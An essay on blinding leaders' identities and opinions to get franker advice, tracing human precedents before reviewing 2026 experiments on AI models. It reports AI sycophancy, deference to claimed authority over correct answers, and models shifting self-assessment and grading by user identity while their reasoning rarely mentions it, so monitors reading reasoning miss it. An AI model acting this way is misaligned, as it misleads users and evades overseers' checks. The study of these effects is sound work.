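Some presidents and their staff have tried to get franker advice by changing who takes part in discussions and who speaks for whom. Brent Scowcroft, George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, is the usual model of the "honest broker," who makes sure that the president hears each department's case fairly and does not use control of the paperwork to win arguments. The departments know that they are advising the president, so the broker does not hide the president's identity or rank. A broker may keep the president's leanings private, but the role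 does not require it. The job also gives one person great power to filter information. If a broker quietly favours one side, the president and the departments might not notice what was left out, whereas the intermediary in the blinded-expert procedure has no reason to prefer either party.

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed a system he called multiple advocacy. Officials with different views would argue their cases in front of the president, who would listen like a magistrate before deciding. George thought this could work only if the advocates had roughly comparable information, staff and skill, if the president took part, and if there was enough time. A custodian, usually the national security adviser, would strengthen weak advocates and bring in new ones for options that had no defender. George worried that custodians who also pushed their own policies would lose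 the other officials' trust.

Multiple advocacy does not conceal the president's identity or rank, and it hides the president's opinion only while the president chooses to listen without commenting. Its main protection against filtering is rivalry, since each side has a reason to bring up the bad news the other left out. This fails when everybody agrees. The vice chairman of the council that produced the Iraq estimate told the Senate committee that outside experts would have amounted to "an amen chorus," because nobody held a different view. A custodian would have had to ask somebody to argue that Iraq had no weapons, and then make sure the president took the argument seriously.

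John F. Kennedy went further during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 by staying away from some of his advisers' meetings. He wanted to keep the crisis secret, so he went on with his planned campaign trips. His brother Robert, the attorney general, wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that the president also stayed away because people behaved differently in front of him, and even strong-minded advisers often recommended what they thought he wanted. While he was away, the advisers split into groups that favoured a naval blockade or an air strike, wrote out their plans, exchanged them and criticised each other's. They knew who had written what, unlike the members of the anonymous panel at RAND.

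The advisers knew they were advising Kennedy, so his absence hid only his reactions, and it hid those imperfectly. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, he had told them that the United States was certainly going to take out the missiles. An absent leader's opinions can also reach a group through people who have just spoken with him, and minutes from October 19 record that both Robert Kennedy and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, mentioned having spoken with the president that morning.

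Many accounts contrast this process with the planning of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, when Kennedy attended the meetings and few advisers voiced their doubts. His absence in 1962 may have helped, but it was not the only change. He also encouraged his advisers to challenge one another and brought in people from outside the usual circle, and everyone remembered the earlier disaster. Nor does the peaceful outcome prove that the advice was good, since it depended heavily on what the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to do.

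Kennedy's secret recordings of the meetings also complicate the idea that his presence silenced people. On October 27 he leaned toward accepting a trade in which the Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba and the United States its own from Turkey. Most of his advisers argued against it to his face. By then, however, they had been debating for almost two weeks, and many had committed to positions they had worked out partly without him.

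## Experiments on AI models that know or do not know who is asking

Researchers can send an AI model the same question many times and change only what it knows about the asker, whereas historians cannot rerun the Cuban missile crisis with Kennedy present at every meeting of his advisors. Recent experiments have varied users' names, opinions, claimed expertise and personal details. Unlike trials of peer review and auditions, most of these experiments test advisors.

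### Names that a model recognises

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, includes the user's account e-mail address in the text the model reads. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) used this feature in *User awareness in frontier models* to present Claude with 280 different users. They also named the working folder after each user and added a memory file with the user's name and employer or job.

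Seventy of the users were prominent people in AI, such as company founders and safety researchers. The researchers invented a twin for each of them, with the same employer but an ordinary name. Another 70 users were living celebrities, and the last 70 were invented members of the American public, included as a baseline. Comparing a prominent person with their twin shows the effect of the name, and comparing the twin with the public shows the effect of the employer. When users asked what Claude knew about them, it recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people.

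Each user then gave Claude the same four tasks, with about 100 items in each. The right response to these tasks does not depend on who is asking.

| Task | What Claude had to do | Average shift for prominent people in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting its own conduct | Choose an action in an ethical dilemma, then say how sure it was that it would really act that way | 1.4 percentage points less sure |
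| Estimating its ability | Give its chance of solving a very hard exam question | 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Grading | Score an AI reply from 1 to 10 | 0.11 points lower |
| Borderline requests | Respond to requests that might be harmful | No clear change in refusals |

The first three shifts are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Unknown employees of the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

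Some people produced much larger shifts. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5 points, nearly eight times the typical spread among ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion. It was 14 points more likely to be suspicious of borderline requests from Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 users but eight of the ten with the largest effects. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that any of these people had sought special treatment.

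Simple flattery does not explain the lower confidence and harsher grades, since it would probably have produced more praise and less doubt. Claude may have been adapting to an audience that values caution, which would be a subtler way of pleasing the user. It may also have associated these names with difficult discussions of AI behaviour. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, or whether both are. It mostly measured what the models said about themselves and how they responded to fixed prompts, so it does not show whether they gave better or worse answers.

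Fame alone had little effect. In a version of the first task with Claude's reasoning turned off, its confidence rose by about 0.2 points for the celebrities and fell by more than 1 point for the prominent people in AI. This is some evidence against a general status bias. But the tasks were mostly about AI systems and their conduct, which AI researchers, unlike actors, study. These results don't show whether a question about war would produce a similar shift for a president.

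None of the four groups consisted of political leaders. The celebrities were mostly actors, footballers, singers and tennis players, and the rest worked in other sports, entertainment, modelling, chess or writing. The researchers chose only celebrities born between 1978 and 1995, which would have excluded most heads of government.

Zhong and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on 24 models from six families, comparing Askell with two invented Anthropic employees and two ordinary users. When the user was Askell, 22 models were less confident in their own conduct than with the ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. In the two versions of the grading task, 21 and 22 models gave lower grades. No model shifted significantly the other way. Newer models did not show consistently larger or smaller effects.

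The names with the largest effect differed between models. When the researchers ran all 280 users on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky produced the largest shift, an invented employee of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research came second, and Askell came 45th. Testing one leader's name on one model would therefore be a poor guide to how other models treat that leader.

### What the models do not mention

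People who monitor AI models often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Older models mentioned Askell's name there fairly often. GLM-4.6 referred to the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning traces, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30%. The newest GPT and Claude models in the comparison did so in less than 3%, though their answers still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

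For some of these models, companies release only a summary of the reasoning, which may not mention the user even if the full reasoning does. But turning reasoning off removed only about a fifth of the average shift for prominent people in AI, so most of the effect does not depend on reasoning that a monitor could read. Journals can estimate how often reviewers identify authors by asking reviewers whom they suspect, but an estimate based on a model's reasoning would badly understate how often a name affects its answers.

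Removing part of the identifying information helped only partly. On GLM-5.2, an e-mail address that revealed the user's name and employer lowered confidence by 0.8 points, compared with 1.4 points when the full name and affiliation were also given. Instructions to be objective also narrowed the gap in grading without closing it. Some detailed scoring guides did close it, including three of the four written by AI models.

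The effects may be smaller for questions with clear answers. In a pilot, Zhong and colleagues found no shift when Claude judged whether an AI system had cheated on a task, and they suspect that objective tasks leave little room for a shift. Forensic experts likewise showed less allegiance on the test that required less judgment. It may therefore be safer to ask under one's own name whether a bridge can carry a tank than whether a population would welcome foreign troops.

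### The disagreement over rank

A model can recognise only well-known names, but anyone can claim expertise or high office. Researchers disagree about whether such claims make models more likely to agree with the user.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the user said they believed one of the wrong answers. The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from picking one of the four letters at random. Some users also introduced themselves as beginners, as intermediate or as advanced experts such as professors. This changed each model's agreement rate by at most 4.4 percentage points. The models' internal activity was nearly the same for all three levels of expertise, so they seem to have largely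 ignored the claim.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, reached the opposite conclusion with questions from the American medical licensing exam. After each question they added a hint that someone thought a particular wrong answer was correct. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without a hint. When the hint came from a board-certified physician, accuracy on these questions fell to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma. The same hint from a first-year medical student barely lowered accuracy, and the drop grew with each stage of training in between. In one case, Gemma's reasoning correctly identified the urine values a diabetic patient would have, but Gemma then chose the physician's answer, which contradicted that reasoning.

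*Who Endorsed It?*, an earlier paper by Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), found a similar stepwise pattern in mathematics and law. The more expertise the endorser had, the more correct endorsements raised accuracy and wrong ones lowered it. Models that reason before answering were also affected. Two of the paper's three authors also wrote the medical paper, so the findings are not fully independent.

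| | Wang and colleagues | Joswin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the wrong opinion | The user | Somebody else, whom the prompt describes |
| How the prompt describes expertise | Broad levels, from beginner to advanced | Four stages of medical training |
| Where the opinion appears | Before the question | After the question |
| Questions | 57 academic subjects | Medicine, only questions the model knew |
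| Models | Seven, all small | Three, all small |
| Effect of expertise | At most 4.4 points | From almost none to a collapse in accuracy |

Neither the choice of models nor the choice of questions can be the whole explanation. Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues included questions that their models could not answer, and a model might follow anybody on those. But the models also knew many of the answers, so an effect as large as the physician's should have shown up in the average.

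The main difference may be whether the expert is the user or somebody else, but changing the pronoun in the prompt does not settle this. When Wang and colleagues changed "I believe" to "they believe", the models agreed 13.6 points less on average, yet their internal activity still hardly distinguished beginners from experts. A model may also give more weight to a physician's opinion on a medical question because the title fits the subject. Joswin and colleagues also deliberately put the hint after the question, so the model had already processed the question when it reached the hint. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so the cause of the conflict remains uncertain.

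The best evidence on the difference between users and other sources comes from *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026), which tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. The experiment kept the wrong answer the same and changed only who endorsed it. One version of the prompt attributed the answer to "the verified source", and in the other the user claimed to be a domain expert who was pretty sure of it. The verified source overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that seven of the models had got right without it, and in most models it had a larger effect than the expert user. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and Gemini-3.1-Pro resisted both.

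In a separate test, Kumar and Chopra measured how often three open models gave an endorsed wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. In Qwen3.5, the rate was 72% when the source endorsed the wrong answer and 52% when the user did. The corresponding rates were 75% and 25% in GPT-OSS, and 69% and 35% in OLMo-3.1.

To look for the cause inside the models, they also recorded a model's internal activity with and without an endorsement, took the average difference, and removed that pattern while the model answered. In Qwen3.5, removing the pattern for a source cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 points and with a wrong user by 17. Removing the pattern for a user cut agreement with a wrong source by 11 points and with a wrong user by 42. The two patterns were less separable in OLMo-3.1, where removing either one reduced agreement with the user by about the same amount. A company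 could therefore train a model to stop deferring to its users and still leave it deferring to anything that looks like an authoritative source.

This matters for an intermediary who tries to remove a leader's opinion by rewording it. Changing "I believe that Venezuelans would welcome the raid" to "they believe" might weaken its influence a little, but changing it to "intelligence reports confirm" could strengthen it, even though the leader's name no longer appears.

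Rank can also show in a person's style, which deleting their titles would not hide. Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026), in *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, tested explicit credentials and a sophisticated tone separately, using false claims in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Some of the open models deferred more to the tone than to the credentials, and the effect varied between regional varieties of Spanish and Portuguese. An expert who writes casually could therefore get a franker reply than a layperson who writes like a professor.

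Zhong and colleagues also found that a job description can affect newer models. They varied only the jobs of 32 invented employees of AI companies. When the user's job was to test AI models for misbehaviour, Claude's confidence in its own conduct fell by 3.8 points, more than twice the average drop for prominent people in AI. With reasoning turned off, the drop was 1.7 points. So replacing a name with a description of the person's role could increase the effect of identity.

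All of these claims are about knowledge. A physician's opinion is evidence about a medical question, so giving it more weight can be reasonable, but choosing it over a correct answer is a mistake. None of these experiments tested whether a model agrees more with someone because they hold high office.

### Turning opinions into questions

The evidence that a stated opinion changes the answer is stronger than the evidence on rank. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens when an opinion is rephrased as a question. The researchers used 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as a plain statement, a belief and a firm conviction, both for and against. They wrote each belief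 and conviction twice, once beginning with "I" and once with "the user". They sent the resulting 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Two AI graders scored the replies for sycophancy, which included excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, fitting the user's preferences and seeking to validate the user. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to statements and opinions scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores also rose with the user's certainty. Opinions that began with "I" produced more sycophancy than the same opinions attributed to "the user".

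Dubois and colleagues then compared several remedies. In one, they told the model not to be sycophantic. In another, the model first rewrote the user's opinion as a question and then answered it. In a third, a separate model rewrote the opinion and passed on only the question. The table converts their estimates into odds, compared with the same model answering the opinion without any remedy.

| Remedy | Odds of a more sycophantic reply |
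|---|---|
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | About 1.9 times lower |
| The model rewrites the opinion as a question, then answers | About 2.6 times lower |
| Another model rewrites it, and the answering model sees only the question | About 5.4 times lower |

The last remedy is the closest thing in these experiments to an intermediary between a leader and an AI advisor. The answering model never saw the opinion, so it had nothing to agree with. When the same model did both jobs, it still saw the opinion, which may be why the effect was weaker. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" lowered the odds by a factor of only about 1.3, less than simply telling the model not to be sycophantic.

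Part of the improvement may come from the way the graders measured sycophancy. A reply can hardly agree too much with a question that expresses no opinion, so its score is low partly by definition. The questions had no correct answers, and Dubois and colleagues did not test whether the replies became more accurate. Two of the tested models also served as the graders. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were much less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o, so rewriting questions may reduce sycophancy less in newer models.

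Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change the meaning of a user's prompt. A minister who writes "I am convinced the ceasefire will fail" may want the model to look for holes in that judgment. If the rewriting turns this into "Will the ceasefire fail?", the model might give a forecast and never address the minister's reasons.

### Personal profiles

Chatbots increasingly remember facts about their users, and an intermediary would normally remove these too. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested how such facts affect nine models' answers. They invented 500 user profiles by randomly combining traits such as age, education, social status and personality. For each question they obtained one reply with a random profile and one without, and an AI judge compared the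 two. If profiles made no difference, the judge would pick the personalised reply as more validating, for example, about 50% of the time.

| Setting | More emotional validation | More hedging | More accepting of the user's framing or position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 66% | 70% | 27% |
| Judging whether the user was at fault | 64% | 68% | 51% |
| Debate | – | – | 70% |

When given a profile of the user, the models became warmer and less direct when they gave advice or judged the user's behaviour. They also became much more likely to challenge the user's description of a personal problem. In a debate, however, they became more open to the user's position. Kelley and Riedl think the details make the model play its role more fully, so that an advisor diagnoses more and a conversation partner concedes more.

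A test with one model, Qwen3 235B, suggests that the personal details themselves cause the effect in debates. Bare demographic facts were enough to make the model more open to the user's view, while adding neutral, impersonal text had no effect. In ten-round debates, also with Qwen, giving the model a profile of its opponent did not significantly increase how often it abandoned its position, but the model abandoned it more often when the opponent argued from supposed personal experience. On factual exam questions, the profile did not systematically increase sycophancy, and the user's objection to the answer mattered instead.

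For a leader, the debate result favours removing personal details, because leaders often argue for a plan they already support. The advice result favours keeping them, since a model that knows nothing about the asker may accept a badly framed problem. But the profiles were random, so the model may have challenged users by blaming the problem on unrelated personality traits. The judge recorded whether the model challenged the user but did not check whether the challenge was correct.

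### AI reviewers and debaters without names

Companies and conferences also use AI models as judges, and researchers have tested whether the models favour certain authors. *Prestige over merit* (2025) audits AI peer reviewers by varying the authors' identities, and uses studies of human reviewers as its benchmark. That benchmark is not fully settled, because the audit describes a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, apparently Blank's, as showing that blind review lowered acceptance for authors from top-ranked institutions, while in Boudreau's account authors at the very top departments lost little. An AI reviewer that favours prestigious authors would resemble some human reviewers, but this bears on advice only when the person asking also wrote the plan.

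In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed identity labels from debates between AI models. In a typical debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The prompts usually label each answer as the model's own or another's. The researchers measured how often a model that disagreed with another switched to the other's answer and how often it kept its own. With the labels, Qwen-32B's rate of switching on MMLU questions was 0.608 higher than its rate of keeping its answer. Without them, the gap was 0.024.

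Their explanation treats each answer as having a number of units of belief. Suppose a model begins with 4 units for its own answer and 2 for the other model's. If it gives other models' replies more weight than its own, it might add 1 unit for its own earlier reply and 5 for the other model's. The totals are then 5 and 7, so it switches 58% of the time. Without labels it cannot tell which reply was its own, so it adds 3 units to each, and only its original belief favors one answer over the other. The totals become 7 and 5, and it switches 42% of the time.

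The result shows that removing a label can remove the bias that depends on it. It is less clear that the answers improve, because models can balance switching and staying whether they are right or wrong. The labels also carried no useful information when all the debaters were copies of the same model. If one debater had been much more reliable than the others, hiding which one it was would have discarded evidence, as blind review does when an author's record is a good guide to a paper. These debates also hid who gave an answer, whereas a blinded route to an advisor hides who will receive it.

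### The missing test

None of these experiments sent a political leader's question to a model both with and without the leader's name. Zhong and colleagues varied real names but included no group of politicians and did not ask about world events. *Ask Don't Tell* removed the user's opinion from questions with no right answer. Wang and colleagues used questions with right answers, but their models were small and already old.

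A direct test could send the model six versions of each question, giving the leader's name, only the leader's rank, or neither, each with and without the leader's opinion. It would need questions whose answers nobody knew when the model was trained but are known now, such as whether a ceasefire held.

It would also need many questions. Zhong and colleagues estimated that an ordinary user's average over 100 questions typically varies by chance by 0.45 points for confidence and 2.8 points for suspicion. Random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing the suspicion figure to 0.7 points would take about 1,600 questions. A change in Claude's confidence as large as the one for Askell would stand out after 100. Comparing a single pair of answers, such as Grok's replies to Trump and to an anonymous user about Venezuela, would show almost nothing.

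Even a careful test of this kind would miss some influences. Zhong and colleagues cite a report by the software developer Simon Willison that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. Hiding the asker's identity does not stop a model from consulting its owner's views if it does so whoever is asking.

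## How a blinded route to an AI advisor would work

In the experiments on AI models, stating an opinion changed the answer more reliably than claiming a high rank did. An intermediary who wants franker advice for a leader therefore has to remove the leader's opinion from the question as well as the leader's name.

### A finance minister's question

Suppose Elena Varga, finance minister of the invented country of Ruritania, favours a fuel subsidy and wants to know whether it will work. The intermediary could send the AI model any of four versions of her question.

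| Version | Message | What this step takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "I am Elena Varga, finance minister of Ruritania. I plan to hold petrol at 1.20 a litre for a year instead of letting it rise to 1.60. I am convinced this will protect poor families. Will it work?" | Nothing |
| Name and office removed | "I plan to hold petrol at 1.20 a litre in Ruritania for a year instead of letting it rise to 1.60. I am convinced this will protect poor families. Will it work?" | Her name and title |
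| Opinion also removed | "Ruritania may hold petrol at 1.20 a litre for a year instead of letting it rise to 1.60. Will this protect poor families?" | Her conviction, and the "I plan" that showed she had the power to act |
| Neutral question | "If Ruritania held petrol at 1.20 a litre for a year instead of letting it rise to 1.60, how would the incomes of poor, middling and rich households change, and what would it cost the government?" | The hint about which answer would be welcome |

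Deleting the name and title hides very little, because an ordinary citizen cannot hold down the price of petrol. Removing the opinion hides much more, but the third version is still only about the benefit Varga hopes for.

An honest advisor could answer yes to the third version. Suppose Ruritanians buy 5 billion litres of subsidised petrol a year, and the poorest fifth of households buy 8% of it. At 0.40 a litre, the subsidy costs 2 billion, of which 160 million goes to the poorest fifth. Poor families do gain, as Varga believes. An answer to the neutral question would also cover where the other 1.84 billion goes.

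The intermediary has made the question more useful by adding cost and richer households, which Varga did not ask about. The intermediary has also decided what "work" means, but Varga may have meant that the subsidy would prevent a lorry drivers' strike. Showing her the neutral question before sending it would catch this kind of mistake.

All four versions name Ruritania because the answer depends on how many poor families there own cars and whether bus fares follow the price of petrol.

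### From the message to a revised answer

A complete route would have seven stages. Each has a human precedent, but the evidence behind these precedents varies a lot.

| Stage | Closest human precedent | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the message and keep the key | Journal editor, or an orchestra's personnel manager | Argument alone: somebody must hold the key, but nobody has tested who does it best |
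| Strip name and rank | Manuscripts and telescope proposals without names | Trials and policy changes, all with judges |
| Rewrite the question | Terms of reference for an intelligence estimate | Case history, and officials wrote the terms to define the question, not to hide anyone's opinion |
| Mix with other people's questions | Google's queue of randomly assigned code reviews | A comparison within a trial, but nobody randomly assigned the reviews to the queue |
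| Answer | Blinded expert witness | One trial with advisors, at RAND, which found little or no gain in accuracy |
| Record the blind answer | The blinded expert's written report | Argument, and the case history of a 2002 meeting on Iraq that nobody recorded |
| Reveal context and revise | Reviewers who learned authors' names after scoring | One conference's policy and part of one trial, both with judges |

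At the stripping stage, deleting Varga's name from the message is not enough if other software gives it to the model. Zhong and colleagues point out that a model working on someone's computer can also find their name in personal files or in the settings of programming tools. The intermediary therefore has to open a new session under its own account, without access to Varga's files or to any memory of her earlier conversations.

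The intermediary must also decide which personal details the answer depends on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, built software that does this. It looks for phrases such as "I am a senior citizen" and uses a language model to judge whether removing each one would change the information needed to answer. It deletes the irrelevant phrases and gets an answer to the remaining text. It can then adapt the answer's style to the user, but it discards the adapted version if the meaning has changed.

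Zhang and colleagues tried 18 identities, such as "unemployed" and "PhD", on three open models. The quality of the answers normally varied a little with the identity, and the software cut this variation by 77% on average. In one test of the model Llama, accuracy for a given identity typically differed from the average by 0.89 percentage points without the software and 0.15 with it. Much of this improvement follows from the design, since questions become nearly identical once they no longer mention an identity. A more informative result is that answers with the software were about as accurate as answers to questions that had never mentioned an identity (80.5% compared with 80.3%).

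The researchers checked 500 rewritten questions by hand and agreed with 98.8% of them, so the software made about six mistakes. It deleted "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair, and kept "full-time worker" in a question about Americans' working hours. None of the 18 identities was a political leader, and the software does not remove opinions.

The best evidence for the rewriting stage comes from Dubois and colleagues, who had a separate model turn opinions into questions. A minister could instead try telling the advisor to ignore who she is. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested such instructions on GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and measured how much the odds of a "yes"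 changed when the text mentioned the person's race and gender.

Telling the models to answer as if they did not know these facts moved them further from their blind answers. On the researchers' scale, the average distance became 2.4 times as large in GPT-4.1 and four times as large in Qwen. Giving the model a redacted text later in the same conversation did not solve the problem either. The answers came much closer to the blind ones when the researchers showed the models what a fresh copy had answered after reading only the redacted text. The advisor therefore has to be a copy that has never seen Varga's message.

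If a model starts each session afresh, mixing Varga's questions with her staff's does not change what it reads when it answers hers. Mixing does keep the account itself from revealing an important asker, and it makes Varga's questions harder to pick out in the AI company's logs. If the ministry sends 20 questions about fuel prices in a month and one is Varga's, a random guess has a 5% chance of being right. If nobody else asks about fuel, mixing does not conceal her question.

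The model should then answer the neutral question several times, because its answers vary by chance. The intermediary stores every answer before anyone adds anything to the question, so Varga cannot later keep only the most welcome one.

At the last stage, the intermediary reveals what the advisor needs, giving facts first and the opinion last, if at all. Suppose the blind estimate is that the subsidy would keep 40,000 people out of poverty. The intermediary then passes on Varga's knowledge that bus companies have privately agreed to freeze fares if petrol stays at 1.20, and the model raises its estimate to 70,000. Finally, the intermediary adds that the minister is convinced the subsidy will work, and the estimate rises to 90,000. The first increase rests on evidence and the second only on her opinion, so Varga should use 70,000. She can then add her own judgment without counting it twice.

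This works only if the model revises its answer for good reasons and not bad ones, and current models are poor at telling them apart. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models exam questions with a suggestion that contradicted their own answer. Half of the suggestions were right. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% of the time when it came from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time. Sonnet 5 would probably accept both the bus agreement and the minister's conviction, while Opus 5 might resist both.

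Instructions against sycophancy made the models less likely to change their answers in response to evidence, as well as to the user's opinion. Hiding the opinion avoids this trade-off in the blind answer, though not after the opinion is revealed, because the model can still respond fully to any evidence in the question.

Christian and Mazor also found that some bias returned at this point. They gave the models opposing accounts of 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates, and labelled one side as the user's. When shown a blinded copy's decision, GPT-4.1 followed it 83% of the time if it favoured the user and 76% if it did not. Recording the blind answer makes such a shift visible. Both models in the experiment are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

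### Privacy and candour in existing services

Several services already pass questions to AI models without saying who is asking, mostly to protect the asker's privacy. A blinded route to an advisor instead aims for candour, an answer that isn't slanted to suit the asker.

For example, the search company DuckDuckGo says its chat service, Duck.ai, removes details such as the user's internet address before forwarding a message, so requests seem to come from DuckDuckGo. The model companies have agreed to delete messages and replies as soon as they have answered. But DuckDuckGo's *Do any of these providers see my prompts?* explains that they still need to see the text. Varga's original message would therefore reach the model with her name, office and opinion still in it.

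OpenAnonymity also changes the text, replacing names and organisations with placeholders and smoothing out signatures, emoji and catchphrases. *SurrogateShield* (2026) replaces identifying details with realistic stand-ins and puts the real ones back into the reply. This works well for a customer's name in a letter, but a tool that replaced Ruritania with another country could get Varga an answer about the wrong economy. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) comes closer to the reveal stage, since it can later restore selected details for people with permission to see them. These tools remove identifying details, so they would leave in an opinion such as "I am convinced this will protect poor families", which contains none.

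Governments have also built gateways. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to federal agencies, runs USAi, a platform that offers models from several companies. According to its privacy assessment, GSA (2026), the platform holds each user's name, work e-mail address, organisation and role, while AI service providers receive the text of questions and answers. However, according to GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, the model vendors have no access to the questions or answers. Both statements can be true if the "service providers" are the cloud companies that host the models and the "vendors" are the companies that made them.

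The European Commission runs a similar service, GPT@EC. According to EDPS (2026), a notice from the EU's data protection supervisor to its own staff, the Commission logs the user's identity, e-mail and internet address. Some models run on the Commission's own servers and others in commercial clouds, whose operators store nothing and may not look at the questions. The Dutch government relies less on outside companies with Vlam-chat, which runs European models in a government data centre. Before its 2026 launch, eight ministries, including Finance, pledged to take part, according to NL Digital Government.

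These services keep information from outsiders for stated reasons of security and data protection, and may also provide some candour by accident. If only the text of a question leaves USAi, a minister who typed the neutral question herself would be fairly well hidden from the model. But privacy doesn't guarantee candour. A model on Varga's own laptop could keep all her data private and still flatter her, because it might have information that identifies her.

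### How an AI advisor differs from a human one

A human advisor who has heard the minister's opinion cannot go back to not knowing it. Christian and Mazor cite hindsight bias research in which people could not reliably work out what they would have thought without a piece of information, even when offered a reward. Peer review trials therefore had to compare different reviewers, but an AI model can answer the same question once blind and once named, in separate sessions.

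Varga should compare the original message with the third version, because they ask nearly the same thing. Suppose the model answers that the subsidy will protect poor families in 18 of 20 sessions with the original and in 11 of 20 with the third version. Her identity and opinion together would then have raised the share of sessions giving that answer by about 35 percentage points. Testing the second version would show how much of that increase came from her name and office. Comparing the original with the neutral question would mix the effect of hiding the minister with the effect of asking a broader question. Even the comparison with the third version cannot show which answer is correct, since the model may lean the wrong way in both.

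An AI model also has no career to protect, but training on people's approval may have left it with a habit of agreeing that doesn't depend on who is listening. Shapira and colleagues told four recent models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief misled the models about equally either way. Telling the model that the minister will never read its answer would therefore probably achieve little, while removing her opinion leaves it nothing to agree with. However, the study used exam questions and invented users, and Zhong and colleagues found that some well-known names do change a model's behaviour.

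The small candidate pool is a bigger problem for leaders than for scientists who submit papers. Ruritania has one finance minister, and the model may recognize her style from years of speeches. Each further question narrows the pool. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI company could link anonymous conversations to users it already knew. The researchers treated the latest quarter of a set of real conversations as anonymous and, for each one, looked for the most similar earlier conversation.

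This method linked at least one new conversation to the right person for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers with earlier conversations on file. For ordinary chatbot users, in a much larger pool, it did so for up to 10%. In both cases it also wrongly matched about 10% of the people who were not on file to someone who was. Rewriting the text, including with OpenAnonymity's tool, made little difference, partly because a single recognisable conversation is enough to identify a person.

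Those figures measure a loss of privacy, which does not necessarily make the model's answers less candid. The model that answers Varga does not normally search the company's records for her earlier conversations, so it can adjust its answer to her only if it recognises her from her message. An intermediary might therefore hide her from the model even if it cannot hide her from a determined company.

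Finally, an advisor sometimes needs to know part of the identity that the route hides. Varga may be able to change fuel duty by decree but need parliament's consent for cash payments, so advice that ignores her legal powers could be useless. The gateway must know who she is to decide which secret documents the model may use for her. The advice also has to fit Ruritania. The intermediary can often pass on the relevant fact without naming her office, for example by writing that the government can change fuel duty at once but needs a new law to pay households directly.

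Much of this can wait until the reveal, because Varga's legal powers become relevant only when she asks what to do next.

### Checking the intermediary

Whoever rewrites the question can influence the answer. "How much of the subsidy would reach the richest households?" and "How much would bus fares rise without the subsidy?" both sound neutral, but the first prompts an argument against Varga's plan and the second an argument for it. The model cannot correct for this because it never sees the original question. A sycophancy test would also miss it, because neither question contains an opinion to agree with.

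An aide who rewrites questions may slant them for the same reasons that staff filter bad news, such as loyalty or fear of trouble. Software has no such motives, but a program that served every ministry would repeat the same mistake in all of them. If two rewriters worked separately, the minister could compare their versions and spot some of these problems. The intermediary should also store every version of the question so that someone else can check later what changed.

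An auditor could take a random sample of these records and send the original and rewritten questions to fresh copies of the model. The test has to suit the purpose. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that two common tests of sycophancy ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Google's Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. A simple check is to ask the question once on behalf of a minister who favours the subsidy and once on behalf of one who opposes it. A model that tells both ministers they are right has contradicted itself, even if nobody knows whether the subsidy will work. The paper's title suggests that a model may also behave differently depending on how people reach it, so the auditor should test it through the gateway the minister uses.

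Some of the tools needed to audit blinding already exist. GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, told FedScoop (2025) that USAi lets agencies compare models head to head and records signs of bias in them. An audit of blinding would instead compare one model's answers to two versions of a question.

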